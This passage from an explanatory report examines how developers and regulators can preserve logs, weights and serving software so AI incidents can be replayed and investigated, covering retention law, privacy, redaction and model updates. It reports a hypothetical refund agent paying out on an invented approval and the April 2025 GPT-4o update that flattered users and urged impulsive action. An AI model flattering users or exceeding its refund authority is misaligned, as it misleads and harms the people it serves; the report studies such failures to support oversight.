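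Cost is the most obvious objection, but the storage itself is cheap. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, three copies of a 2-terabyte checkpoint would cost

3 × 2 × $20 × 120 months = $14,400

over ten years. Developers also serve many versions of a model, but even 50 of them would cost $720,000. That is a small sum for a company with annual revenue of more than $500 million, the level at which California's strictest duties begin. Keeping the old software and suitable hardware in working order would probably cost more, and a small developer would feel it.

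Theft is a more serious problem, because a duty to archive weights would create more copies to steal. The EU's template treats the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. While a model is in use, one encrypted offline copy adds little risk, because the weights are already on many servers. After the model is retired, that copy may be the only one left to steal. The danger is greatest for models with strong hacking abilities, which investigators may also most need to examine. Splitting the decryption key among several people or institutions would reduce the risk but not remove it.

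A duty to keep weights could also conflict with a duty to delete them. The US Federal Trade Commission's 2021 settlement with the photo app company Everalbum required it to delete models it had trained on users' photos without proper consent. Any retention law would need an exception for such orders, perhaps with time for a sealed replay before deletion.

A limited duty would meet most of these objections. Developers would keep each checkpoint they serve, with the software that runs it, for as long as the law requires anyone to keep that system's logs. After a serious incident, they would suspend deletion until the investigation ended. The duty would also have to cover internal models that can act on real systems to be useful in a case like OpenAI's.

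In the table, "none stated" means that the provisions described above contain no express duty.

| Rule | Who it binds, and from when | Logs | Documentation | Weights | Software to run them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | At least six months, if under their control | Ten years, for providers | None stated | Versions described; no copy required |
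| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, formally from August 2026 | None stated | Incident report | No change that may affect the evaluation before informing authorities | Same as for weights |
| AI Act, Article 75a | Companies under the AI Office, since summer 2026 | If ordered | If ordered | Possibly, if ordered | Possibly, if ordered |
| AI Act, Article 55, and Code of Practice | Developers of models with systemic risk, since August 2025; the Code only if they sign | Material gathered on an incident, five years | Ten years under the Code | None stated | None stated |
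| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, since January 2026 | None stated | Unredacted safety documents, five years | None stated | None stated |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, from January 2027 | None stated | Close to California's rules | None stated | None stated |
| US duty to preserve evidence | Anyone who reasonably expects a lawsuit, from that moment | If relevant | If relevant | Arguably, if relevant and proportionate | Arguably, if relevant and proportionate |

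## Privacy limits on keeping and reading logs

Some laws require companies to keep logs, but other laws and many customer contracts push them to delete logs early. A replay needs the exact text that the model received, which may include things the writer wanted few people to see. If the camera shop's customer had explained that she reported the damage late because she was having chemotherapy, the log of the $900 refund would contain medical information. Law firms and banks that use AI may have client secrets in almost every log. Chan and colleagues note that a company running an AI system may choose not to store its inputs, out of respect for users' privacy.

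### What the GDPR allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. It applies to the refund agent if the shop sells to customers in the EU because, unlike the AI Act's logging rules, it isn't limited to high-risk systems. The shop is the controller, which decides why and how to use the data. The model's provider is normally a processor, which handles the data on the shop's instructions. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the processor is Anthropic for its own API, Amazon for Claude on Amazon Bedrock, and Google for Claude on Google Cloud.

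The principle of purpose limitation allows a company to collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and bars later uses that are incompatible with them. The customer wrote to get her money back. Finding out why the agent paid her is close to that purpose, and the shop would have a stronger case if its privacy notice mentioned incident investigations. Training a new model on her email would be harder to justify.

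Under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, a company may keep data in identifiable form only as long as it needs the data for the purpose it was collected for. The GDPR doesn't set a specific number of days. The shop could justify keeping emails for as long as a customer or bank can dispute a payment, but it couldn't justify keeping them forever in case an investigator someday wants them.

People can also demand that a company erase their data, for example when the company no longer needs it or had no lawful basis for using it. The company can refuse to erase data that EU or national law requires it to keep, such as logs under the AI Act's six-month minimum, or data that it needs to bring or defend a legal claim. If the customer had invented the manager's agreement and then asked the shop to delete her email, the shop could refuse while it tried to recover the $900. Other exceptions cover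 freedom of expression, public health and some research.

The exception for legal claims may not cover all the data a good investigation needs. To judge whether a feature in the model's activations was unusual, an investigator might compare the incident with 99 ordinary refunds. The customers who emailed about those refunds have no dispute with the shop, so the shop needs a separate reason to keep their emails. Keeping health details also requires one of the stricter legal grounds that the GDPR sets for sensitive data.

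### How long developers keep conversations

The table gives OpenAI's and Anthropic's retention periods as of November 2026. The periods for consumers come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. Those for API customers come mainly from OpenAI's guide to API data and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*. Under zero data retention (ZDR), which customers need approval to use, the provider doesn't store prompts or responses after answering the request.

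| Traffic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to five years in de-identified form if the user allows training |
| Ordinary API requests | Up to 30 days in the logs used to detect abuse | Up to 30 days |
| Requests flagged as misuse | Longer where necessary to prevent harm, with no fixed limit | Up to two years; the classifiers' scores up to seven years |
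| ZDR customers | Nothing, except images flagged as possible child abuse material | Nothing, except flagged content for up to two years and data the law requires |

Anthropic's *API and data retention* page describes conversation content as not retained by default for most models, but its help page gives a retention period of 30 days. Because the two pages don't quite agree, the shop should ask for the period in writing.

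Thirty days is too short for many investigations. If the shop audits its refunds every 90 days, the provider will have deleted the logs from roughly the first 60 days by the time of each audit. The longer retention period for flagged requests would rarely help, because the classifiers look for violations of the usage policy and a polite exchange about a refund contains none. Under ZDR, Anthropic still keeps the safety classifiers' results, so an investigator might learn that a request had looked harmless but not what it contained.

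How long the evidence survives can also depend on which product a developer chose. Anthropic keeps transcripts from its Managed Agents service until the customer deletes them, and OpenAI does the same with its Conversations API, even for customers with ZDR. OpenAI also gives business customers a compliance log, but keeps it for only 30 days and advises customers who want it for longer to download it continuously.

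### Exceptions for the newest models

In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering ZDR as a standard option for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models that require at least 30 days of retention on every platform: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Ezell and colleagues' 2025 survey of retention policies predates this change.

Anthropic introduced the rule to detect misuse. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. Each may look harmless alone, so the pattern appears only when a classifier can examine them together. The rule also helps incident investigators, because the provider keeps the text for a month.

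As a temporary exception to the rule, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention (ZDR) for internal business applications until a new storage system is ready. Amazon Web Services (AWS) requires customers to agree that it may retain their data and share it with the model's developer, but Anthropic says the retained data stays within AWS. An investigator may therefore have to ask both companies who holds the text.

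OpenAI has kept zero data retention (ZDR) for its most advanced models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's policy, but the exceptions in OpenAI's guide make the difference smaller. OpenAI may withdraw ZDR for specific customers and models after written notice. It may then keep their content in encrypted logs that no person reviews unless the law requires it. If it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. The encrypted logs might be useless for a replay even if they contained the refund, because nobody could ordinarily read them.

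### Conversations that engineers could not read

Anthropic ran into this problem in 2025, when three faults in its servers made some of Claude's answers worse for several weeks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for contexts of up to a million tokens. This affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16 per cent in the worst hour.
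- From 25 August, a configuration error sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens that didn't belong, such as Thai characters in an English answer.
- New code for choosing tokens exposed a bug in the compiler for Google's TPU chips. The routine that finds the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

Anthropic's internal controls limit when engineers can look at users' conversations, particularly those that users haven't reported as feedback. The company says these controls protected users but kept engineers from examining the interactions they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs.

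It doesn't estimate how much delay this caused, and it also attributes the delay to Anthropic's own tests, which didn't detect the decline in quality. The text of a conversation would not have been enough to reproduce the compiler bug, which came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The faulty routine also gave correct results on ordinary processors. An engineer who had the whole conversation but used a different batch size could have received a good answer. Anthropic never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 and removed the new code there as a precaution.

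Much of the missing information was technical. Finding the misrouted requests requires a record of which server handled each request, and reproducing the compiler bug requires the batch size. A provider can keep these records much longer than the conversations with little loss of privacy, although the records may still count as personal data if linked to a customer's account.

### The New York Times order

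In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other plaintiffs, who were suing the company over copyright, wanted them as possible evidence. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and API customers without zero data retention (ZDR), but not the Enterprise and Edu plans. It had no effect on ZDR customers, because OpenAI had never stored their text.

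OpenAI objected that the demand was far too broad, rested on speculation and forced it to break its promise to delete chats within 30 days. Many users were angry. VentureBeat quotes the software engineer Simon Willison, who thought paying API customers might move to providers whose retention policies the order didn't override. The order was also hard to reconcile with the GDPR, since a US court order isn't an obligation under EU or member state law, although the exception for legal claims might apply.

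OpenAI's duty to keep new chats indefinitely ended on 26 September 2025. The company still holds some data from April to September 2025, but it no longer has to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

In November 2025 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that nearly all of them were unrelated to the case, but a district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

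Even an order this broad does little to help incident investigators. OpenAI says that only a small legal and security team can open the preserved data, and only to meet legal obligations. If the refund conversation had been among those chats, an engineer couldn't have used the preserved copy just to study why the agent paid. Removing names also causes fewer problems in a copyright case than in a replay. A lawyer can still see whether an answer repeats a newspaper article, but replaying the conversation without the names gives the model a different input.

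### How redaction changes the result

Suppose the customer, Marta Kowalczyk, wrote that "your manager Daniel Reyes" had agreed to the refund. Before giving the log to an outside investigator, the shop replaces both names with "[NAME]". This affects a replay in several steps:

1. The tokenizer produces different token IDs. If "Daniel Reyes" takes up three tokens and the placeholder takes up four, every later token also moves back by one position.
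2. The activations change from the first altered token onward. Those for the system prompt, which comes before the email, stay the same.
3. The changed activations give different logits where the model picks a tool.

Suppose the model can only issue a refund or pass the case to staff, and it samples at a temperature of 1. If the refund's logit is 0.25 higher than the other option's when the email contains the original names, and 0.25 lower when placeholders replace them, redaction reduces the probability of a refund from 56 to 44 per cent. At a temperature of zero, redaction changes the model's action from issuing the refund to passing the case to staff.

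Redaction can also remove details that explain an incident. If the system prompt says that Daniel Reyes may approve refunds, the model may have matched that name with the one in the email. If both names are replaced with "[NAME]", an investigator can no longer tell whether they were the same. When the agent that screens job applicants rejects someone unfairly, the applicant's name may itself be the cause.

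Forced replay can also produce a false alarm. The agent's final email begins "Dear Ms Kowalczyk". If her name appears earlier in the context, the model might give the surname a probability of 95 per cent, a surprisal of 0.05. If the shop redacted the customer's email but missed her name in the reply, the probability might fall to one in a million and the surprisal would rise to 13.8. The name would then look as if someone had inserted it into the log.

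Automatic tools reduce the work of redaction but don't solve these problems. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026) describes an open-weight model that finds names and bank account numbers in text. The shop could run such a model on its own computers, but it would still have to check for names the model missed and harmless text the model removed.

Someone with access to the original log can measure how much redaction changes the agent's behaviour. The provider could run the agent 1,000 times with each version of the log and give the investigator both refund rates along with the redacted version. If the rates are 42 and 41 per cent, the redacted log is probably good enough for resampling. It still can't support an exact re-run, and the activations may differ even when the rates agree.

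### Protecting the text without altering it too much

Several other arrangements do less damage to the evidence or limit who can read it.

| Arrangement | What it protects | What it costs the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent pseudonyms | Identities, from readers without the list of real names | An exact re-run, and names as a possible cause |
| Short retention, with a hold after an alert | Conversations that nobody has a reason to investigate | Incidents that someone discovers too late, and older runs for comparison |
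| Encryption with split keys | The text, from any one insider or thief | Delay, and the whole log if too many key holders refuse or lose their parts |
| Storage under the customer's control | The text, from the developer's staff | The customer can refuse to share it |
| Analysis on the developer's premises | The text, from wider circulation | Outsiders can't freely repeat the work |
| Transcripts donated by users | Everyone who doesn't donate | Any reliable estimate of how common the fault is |

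Consistent pseudonyms turn Daniel Reyes into the same invented person in the system prompt, the email and the agent's reply. This preserves the match between the prompt and the email and keeps the text natural. If the new name has the same number of tokens, later tokens also keep their positions. The new name still produces different activations, so the provider should compare refund rates here too. The log remains personal data under the GDPR for whoever holds the list of real names.

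Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when an investigation needs more time. They also suggest longer periods where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent can make purchases from a user's account. The default period is long enough only if someone notices the harm before the logs are deleted. The camera shop could compare every refund above $100 with its approval records each night. It would then find the $900 payment the next morning, 29 days before the logs were due to be deleted, and could ask the provider to keep them.

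Encryption allows longer storage with less risk. The key can be split so that any two of three holders, such as the shop, the provider and an independent auditor, can rebuild it. One method hides the key s in a straight line:

f(x) = s + ax (mod p)

Here a is a random number, p is a prime number, and "mod p" means taking the remainder after division by p. Each holder gets one point on the line. With s = 7, a = 5 and p = 11, the points are (1, 1), (2, 6) and (3, 0). Any two points determine the line and therefore the key. A holder with only one point learns nothing about the key, because every possible key has a line that passes through that point. Real keys are far larger but work the same way.

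If the shop encrypts each customer's emails with a separate key, it can erase one customer's text by destroying every copy of that key or, if the key is split into parts, enough of them that it can't be rebuilt. If a hash chain covers the encrypted text, the chain still matches afterwards, so the erasure doesn't look like tampering. But anyone who runs a replay has to decrypt the text first, and splitting the key doesn't limit what that person does with the decrypted text.

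Anthropic and OpenAI are now building systems that leave log storage to the customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated monitoring of logs that a customer can keep in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Alerts go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read the text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system in which OpenAI receives only a limited signal about the type of risk, unless the customer chooses to share more.

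Under this arrangement, a replay needs text held by the customer and weights held by the developer, so either can block an investigation. A customer whose careless system prompt caused the harm has a reason to do so. Neither announcement mentions token IDs, seeds or raw reasoning, so the stored logs may not be complete enough for a replay. A customer that saved the encrypted reasoning from Anthropic's API may have the only surviving copy.

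Researchers who work on the developer's premises, as METR did at OpenAI, can read the original text without taking it away. Anthropic already has controls that could support such work. Only a small group of approved reviewers can open the conversations retained for its newest models, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. But reviewers usually get access because a safety system has flagged the content, so investigating the refund might require a new rule.

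Investigators can answer some questions without reading individual conversations. Anthropic has let outside partners study Claude's use through Anthropic Insights, a system that groups conversations by topic and returns only descriptions and counts. The system might show that unauthorised refunds had become more common since an update, but investigators couldn't use its output to replay the conversations that led to them.

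Donated transcripts give engineers the full text with the sender's permission. After the faults of 2025, Anthropic asked users to keep reporting bad answers and promised better tools for investigating those reports while preserving privacy. It keeps feedback and associated data for five years, far longer than it keeps ordinary API traffic. But reports come only from people who noticed a problem and cared enough to report it, so 60 reports could represent 100 faulty answers or 100,000. The camera shop also can't consent for Marta Kowalczyk, so it should ask her before donating the refund transcript with her medical details in it.

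## After the model has been updated or retired

Suppose Marta Kowalczyk lets investigators use the full transcript of the $900 refund, but the provider has already replaced the model that issued it. What the investigators can still learn depends on which models can be run. Someone may still be able to run the original checkpoint, or only a later version, the successor, may be available. Sometimes only logs are available, as with OpenAI's locked internal model. In a system that keeps learning, the weights may change so often that no saved copy matches the model as it was when it issued the refund.

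| Question | The original can run | Only a successor can run | Only logs are available | The weights keep changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The log shows it | The log shows it | The log shows it | The log shows it |
| Did this model do it? | Forced replay and an exact re-run can test it | Only the provider's records can show it | Only the provider's records can show it | Testable if engineers can rebuild the weights |
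| How often would it happen? | Resampling gives a rate | Only the successor's rate | A count of similar logged cases, if there are enough | A rate from rebuilt weights, or a rough one from nearby snapshots |
| Which input mattered? | Edited re-runs show it | A hypothesis at best | Comparisons between logged cases, without a controlled test | Edited re-runs on rebuilt weights or nearby snapshots |
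| What went on inside? | Forced replay recovers the activations | Only the successor's activations | Nothing, unless someone saved activations | Activations from rebuilt weights, or approximate ones from snapshots |
| Which training step was responsible? | Requires earlier checkpoints and training records too | Training records suggest candidates | Training records suggest candidates | A complete update log can narrow it down to one update |
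| Does the fix work? | Compare the rate of harm with and without it | Shows whether the harm persists, but not how much the fix helped | Only later cases can show it | Compare rebuilt weights with and without it |

### Why a successor is a poor stand-in

An update usually combines many changes. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each major update to the models in ChatGPT involves new post-training, which follows a model's initial training on a large body of text and shapes how it responds. Engineers often test many small adjustments separately, then combine them in one model. A successor can therefore differ from the original in ways unrelated to the incident.

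The developer may also have trained the successor to avoid the fault under investigation. If the original model issues the refund in 42 of 100 runs and the successor in 1 of 100, an investigator who can test only the successor might wrongly attribute the incident to a rare random output.

Two versions can have the same error rate but fail on different inputs. Suppose each version mishandles 50 of the same 1,000 emails, but only 10 emails are mishandled by both. If the incident is a typical failure of the original, the successor has only a 20 per cent chance of failing on it too. A provider could therefore truthfully report that the error rate hadn't changed, even though replaying the incident on the successor would probably not reproduce the failure.

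Forced replay doesn't solve the problem, because the logged text will run through the successor without an error message but produce the successor's activations, not the original model's. It doesn't help much if the successor assigns the text about the same probability as the original did. Related models can write very similar ordinary prose, as *API-TAIL* found with two versions of Qwen, and still differ on a rare decision.

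A change in behaviour doesn't prove that the weights changed. Anthropic's server faults in 2025 made some of Claude's answers worse without an update to the model. To measure the effect of an update, investigators should therefore run the old and new checkpoints on the same inputs, with the same software and settings.

### What a successor can show

Replaying the logged situation on a successor model can show whether it still causes harm. If the camera shop gives the new model Marta's email 1,000 times and it never issues the refund, the true refund rate for that email is probably below about 0.3 per cent. The shop doesn't need the old model to decide from this result whether to switch the agent back on.

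One email is a narrow test, because the provider may have trained the successor on that case or very similar ones. The shop should also try emails that cite a colleague instead of a manager, or a letter instead of a phone call. If the successor refuses the original request but pays out on half of the variations, the fix is too narrow.

The shop still can't tell how much the update helped. The successor's error rate of zero could mean that the provider fixed a serious fault, as it claims, or that the original model almost never made this mistake.

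### Whether interpretability tools still work

Probes and sparse autoencoders built for the original model may not work reliably on its successor. A probe relies on a direction in the activations, and further training can change what that direction represents.

The earlier probe for missing approval was w = (2, −1), with a threshold of 2.5. Unapproved cases averaged (3, 1) and scored 5, while approved ones averaged (1, 2) and scored 0. Suppose that after an update, unapproved cases average (1, 3) and approved ones (2, 1). The old probe now scores them −1 and 3, so it labels both groups wrongly. The information is still there, and a new probe, w = (−1, 2), separates the groups with scores of 5 and 0.

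Real updates may not reverse a probe like this. The evidence described earlier is mixed. Dupre la Tour and Mossing found a "provocative" feature behind two faults caused by narrow training, and amplifying it in models without those faults produced similar behaviour. This suggests some features keep their role through a small amount of extra training. But Anthropic found that the effects of features in Claude Mythos Preview often changed during its later training, so a feature with a familiar label may no longer do the same thing.

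Before using an old tool on a new model, investigators should test it on texts where they know the right answer. For a steering vector, they should also test whether it still changes the model's behavior, because a direction can still indicate a concept after it has stopped influencing the model's actions. Developers can make these tests easier by archiving the probes, autoencoders and labelled texts with each checkpoint. If a tool no longer works on the new model, engineers can use the texts to fit a new one.

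### Comparing two checkpoints

If both versions still run, investigators can study the update itself. Researchers call this model diffing, after the programming tool that lists differences between two files. Investigators compare what the models compute, because training may change nearly all the weights slightly, and a list of those changes would be of little use.

They can start by running the same log through both models and comparing the probabilities at each token:

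Δₜ = ln p_new(yₜ) − ln p_old(yₜ)

Suppose that at the point where the refund agent's reasoning accepts the claim that the manager agreed, the old model gives the logged token a probability of 0.40 and the new one gives it 0.05. The difference in log probability is ln(0.05/0.40) ≈ −2.1. At the refund call a few lines later, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.97, so the difference is only −0.02. The update has made the model less likely to accept the claim, but once the model has accepted it, the model is almost as likely as before to issue the refund.

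Investigators can also compare the two models' activations on the same tokens. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's makes sense only if the models have the same architecture and one was trained from the other, since otherwise the corresponding numbers have no common meaning. An alternative is a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features from both models and can identify features that only one of them uses.

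To test whether a difference matters, the investigator copies activations from the new model into the old one at the tokens of the customer's claim, then samples new continuations. If the refund rate falls from 42 to 5 per cent, the change at those tokens probably explains most of the improvement. If the rate stays at 42 per cent, the relevant change is elsewhere.

The largest difference between two versions of a model often isn't the relevant one, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing found for features. For example, an update may add recent news or change the model's tone, and either could produce larger differences than the fault does.

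Comparing two versions of the model doesn't identify which training step raised the refund rate. To find it, investigators need to resample from checkpoints saved during the training run, then examine the data and rewards from the period when the rate rose.

### Several models called GPT-4o

A product name may not identify which weights a user had, as in the best-known case of a harmful update, which involved GPT-4o. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and made five major updates to the ChatGPT version within a year. Willison (2025) describes that version as a custom model, so a developer who used GPT-4o through the API may not have had the same weights.

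In April 2025 an update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI, it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Within five days, the name GPT-4o covered several combinations of weights and system prompt:

| Time in April 2025 | What ChatGPT ran as GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Until the 24th | The previous version |
| 24th to 25th | Either version, as the rollout progressed |
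| 25th to late on the 27th | The update |
| Late on the 27th to the 28th | The update, with a system prompt changed to limit the damage |
| 28th to about the 29th | Either version, during a rollback that took around 24 hours |
| Afterwards | The previous version |

The date and product name aren't enough to identify the checkpoint used in a conversation on 28 April. An investigator would also need OpenAI's record of which server handled each message and which checkpoint that server was running.

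OpenAI was unusually open about what it thinks caused the problem, but it reported no experiment testing that hypothesis. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

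Suppose, for example, that a frank reply scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.9. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings 0.2, the frank reply has the higher combined score, 0.68 to 0.50. If the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.64, and training makes flattering replies more likely.

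OpenAI could test the explanation by training versions of the model with and without each change. Three changes allow eight combinations, and "among others" means there were more than three changes. Testing the changes separately before launch couldn't have revealed a fault that needed several of them at once. Ezell and colleagues cite this case as an example of a training-related cause that wasn't obvious even to the developer, and note that the science of how such factors produce bad behaviour is still preliminary.

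Investigators could answer some narrower questions by running the old and new checkpoints, without any training. Resampling logged conversations from both would show how much more often the update endorsed a harmful plan, a figure that is missing from OpenAI's account. Running the update with and without the emergency system prompt would show how much the prompt helped. OpenAI observed that stored memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a general effect. Re-running those conversations without the memories could test this for individual users.

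OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the users who tried the update in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its launch process and released the update anyway. An investigator who compared the two versions only by their overall scores could have missed the sycophancy too.

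### Retirement and the lawsuits

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that the model remains available through the API. According to *OpenAI retires GPT-4o model from ChatGPT consumer app*, users can still open their old GPT-4o chats, but GPT-5.2 answers new messages in them. If someone reopened such a chat and asked why it had given certain advice, GPT-5.2 would explain advice that GPT-4o gave.

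By then, GPT-4o was at the centre of many lawsuits. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* reports that California's Judicial Council has combined cases from several counties into one proceeding, the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, because they share questions of law and fact. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts twelve. The lawyers' motion discussed eight of these, five of which involve a death. By June 2026 there were at least 18 related suits, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*.

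The complaints treat GPT-4o as one product, but a replay requires a specific checkpoint, and some of the conversations lasted for many months. The parents of Samuel Nelson allege that ChatGPT gave him dangerous advice about drugs over 18 months. Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death* gives the date of his death as 31 May 2025. GPT-4o did not exist 18 months before that. The last conversation took place about a month after OpenAI rolled back the sycophantic April update, so that update is probably the wrong model for studying it, even though Gizmodo's *Family Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT’s Advice Led to Son’s Overdose Death* mentions the rollback.

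Users had little chance to record for themselves which model version they were using. Harrison Dupré's *ChatGPT Killed a Man After OpenAI Brought Back “Inherently Dangerous” GPT-4o* describes a lawsuit over the death of Austin Gordon, which alleges that users weren't told what had changed in the model or when. OpenAI has partly conceded the point, saying it didn't announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It has promised to communicate such updates in future.

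A lawsuit can also come months after a model is retired. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) reports that Bowen Wan's parents sued on 27 October 2026. Their daughter had died in February, the day before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI told reporters that the case involved an older version of ChatGPT. That makes the old checkpoint more important as evidence, because tests of a newer model can't show what the old one tended to advise.

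No public order in these cases appears to require OpenAI to keep GPT-4o's weights. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) describes the order in the New York Times case as covering output logs. OpenAI may still have to keep the relevant checkpoints under the general duty to preserve evidence.

In one suit, Nelson's parents want GPT-4o permanently destroyed, according to LegalReader, a legal news site. If a court ordered this before experts had examined the model, families in the other cases would lose the chance to test how it responded to the same messages. A court could avoid this conflict by banning the model's use but keeping sealed copies of each version until the last case ends.

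### Keeping weights and keeping them runnable

In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of all publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models it deploys for "significant internal use" from then on.

Zvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, objects that the weights could still be lost if Anthropic shuts down, and proposes that it arrange for someone else to take over preserving them. Anthropic has since partly addressed this in its constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants its models to behave. It says it will try to find a way to preserve the weights even if the company ceases to exist. The same passage makes an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete them.

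The commitment leaves some gaps for investigators. It doesn't clearly cover a checkpoint that only a few employees used for a week, although most of the logged misbehaviour in the Mythos Preview system card came from early versions. It also doesn't mention the serving software. Anthropic records an interview with each model before retiring it, but the model has no memory of its past conversations, so an interview can't replace a replay.

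OpenAI doesn't appear to have made a comparable promise. Its retirement notices cover which products still offer a model. For example, OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* lets some business customers use selected older models for a limited period. Investigators don't need such a promise for models with published weights, such as gpt-oss, because anyone can keep a copy.

Stored weights are useful only to someone who can run them. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that requests to a retired model fail and that customers get at least 60 days' notice before retirement. An older version of the page, *Model Deprecations*, promised at least six months. In 2025, Anthropic gave 76 days' notice for Claude Sonnet 3.5.

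Sixty days' notice of a model's retirement can be shorter than the time it takes to notice an incident. Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November. If the shop's agent had used that model for a refund on 29 September and the shop audited its refunds 90 days later, it would discover the problem on 28 December, four weeks too late to run the model through Anthropic. The shop should treat each retirement notice as a deadline for resampling any open case. If it misses the deadline, it can check whether Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud still offers the model, since they set their own retirement dates.

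Anthropic says it retires models because the cost and complexity of offering them grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but, as an exception, still lets paying users chat with it and developers apply for API access (*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*). Outsiders can therefore resample the model, but they can't read its activations. Anthropic hasn't promised the same access to other retired models.

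An investigation needs an archived model to work for only a few days, and the model doesn't have to serve millions of people. In the comments on *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, one reader suggested occasionally restarting old models, though for the models' sake rather than for investigators. Another replied that this would cost almost as much as running them permanently. The first reader answered that most of the cost comes from serving many users, unless the software a model depends on is hard to reinstall.

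For investigations, the first reader's estimate seems more accurate. Suppose a large model needs 32 GPUs at an assumed $3 an hour each. Running it for one test day costs 32 × 24 × $3 = $2,304, while running it all year costs about $841,000. The engineers' time would add to the cost of the test, but a yearly test would reveal a missing library or an unreadable file while someone who remembered the system could still repair it. The engineers could rerun a few hundred logged requests and check that the model still gave nearly the same log-probabilities.

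### Systems that keep learning

The weights of most deployed language models stay fixed between updates. But if the camera shop ran its own model and trained it every hour on corrections from its staff, the weights at 3.20 in the afternoon, when the agent issued the refund, would differ from those an hour earlier or later. A daily backup wouldn't contain the weights the agent was using when it issued the refund.

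The shop could save a complete snapshot at midnight and log every update after that. In each update, the new weights depend on the old weights, the training examples, the settings and the random numbers:

θₖ = U(θₖ₋₁, examplesₖ, settingsₖ, random numbersₖ)

Here U is the training program. If the refund came after the fifteenth update of the day, an engineer would load the midnight snapshot θ₀ and repeat updates 1 to 15. At ten minutes per update, this would take two and a half hours. Each logged request should include the number of the update its server had loaded, because servers may switch to new weights at different times.

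*Hindsight Logging for Model Training* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2021) develops this approach for researchers who discover after a training run that they should have recorded more. Recording everything would slow down training, and restarting the run would take too long. Their tool, flor, saves checkpoints during the run and logs little else. The researcher later adds instructions to record whatever is missing and repeats only the relevant part. In their tests, saving the checkpoints could add as little as 7 per cent to the training time, and replays were orders of magnitude faster than retraining from scratch.

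If the researcher only wants to know the state after a block of training, flor saves time by loading the saved result instead of running the block again. It has to rerun the block if the researcher wants something from inside it, such as the activations. Several machines can rerun blocks at once, each starting from a different checkpoint. For the shop, repeating all the hourly updates of a 30-day month would take 120 hours on one machine but four hours on 30 machines, each working through one day.

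A snapshot has to contain more than the weights. Training programs often also keep running averages for each weight and a schedule that changes the size of the updates over time. Garcia and colleagues describe a checkpoint that lacks this schedule. Their tool restores it by going through the program from the start, running the quick steps that set the schedule and loading saved results in place of the slow ones. An engineer who loaded only the weights and continued training would use the wrong schedule and end up with a different model.

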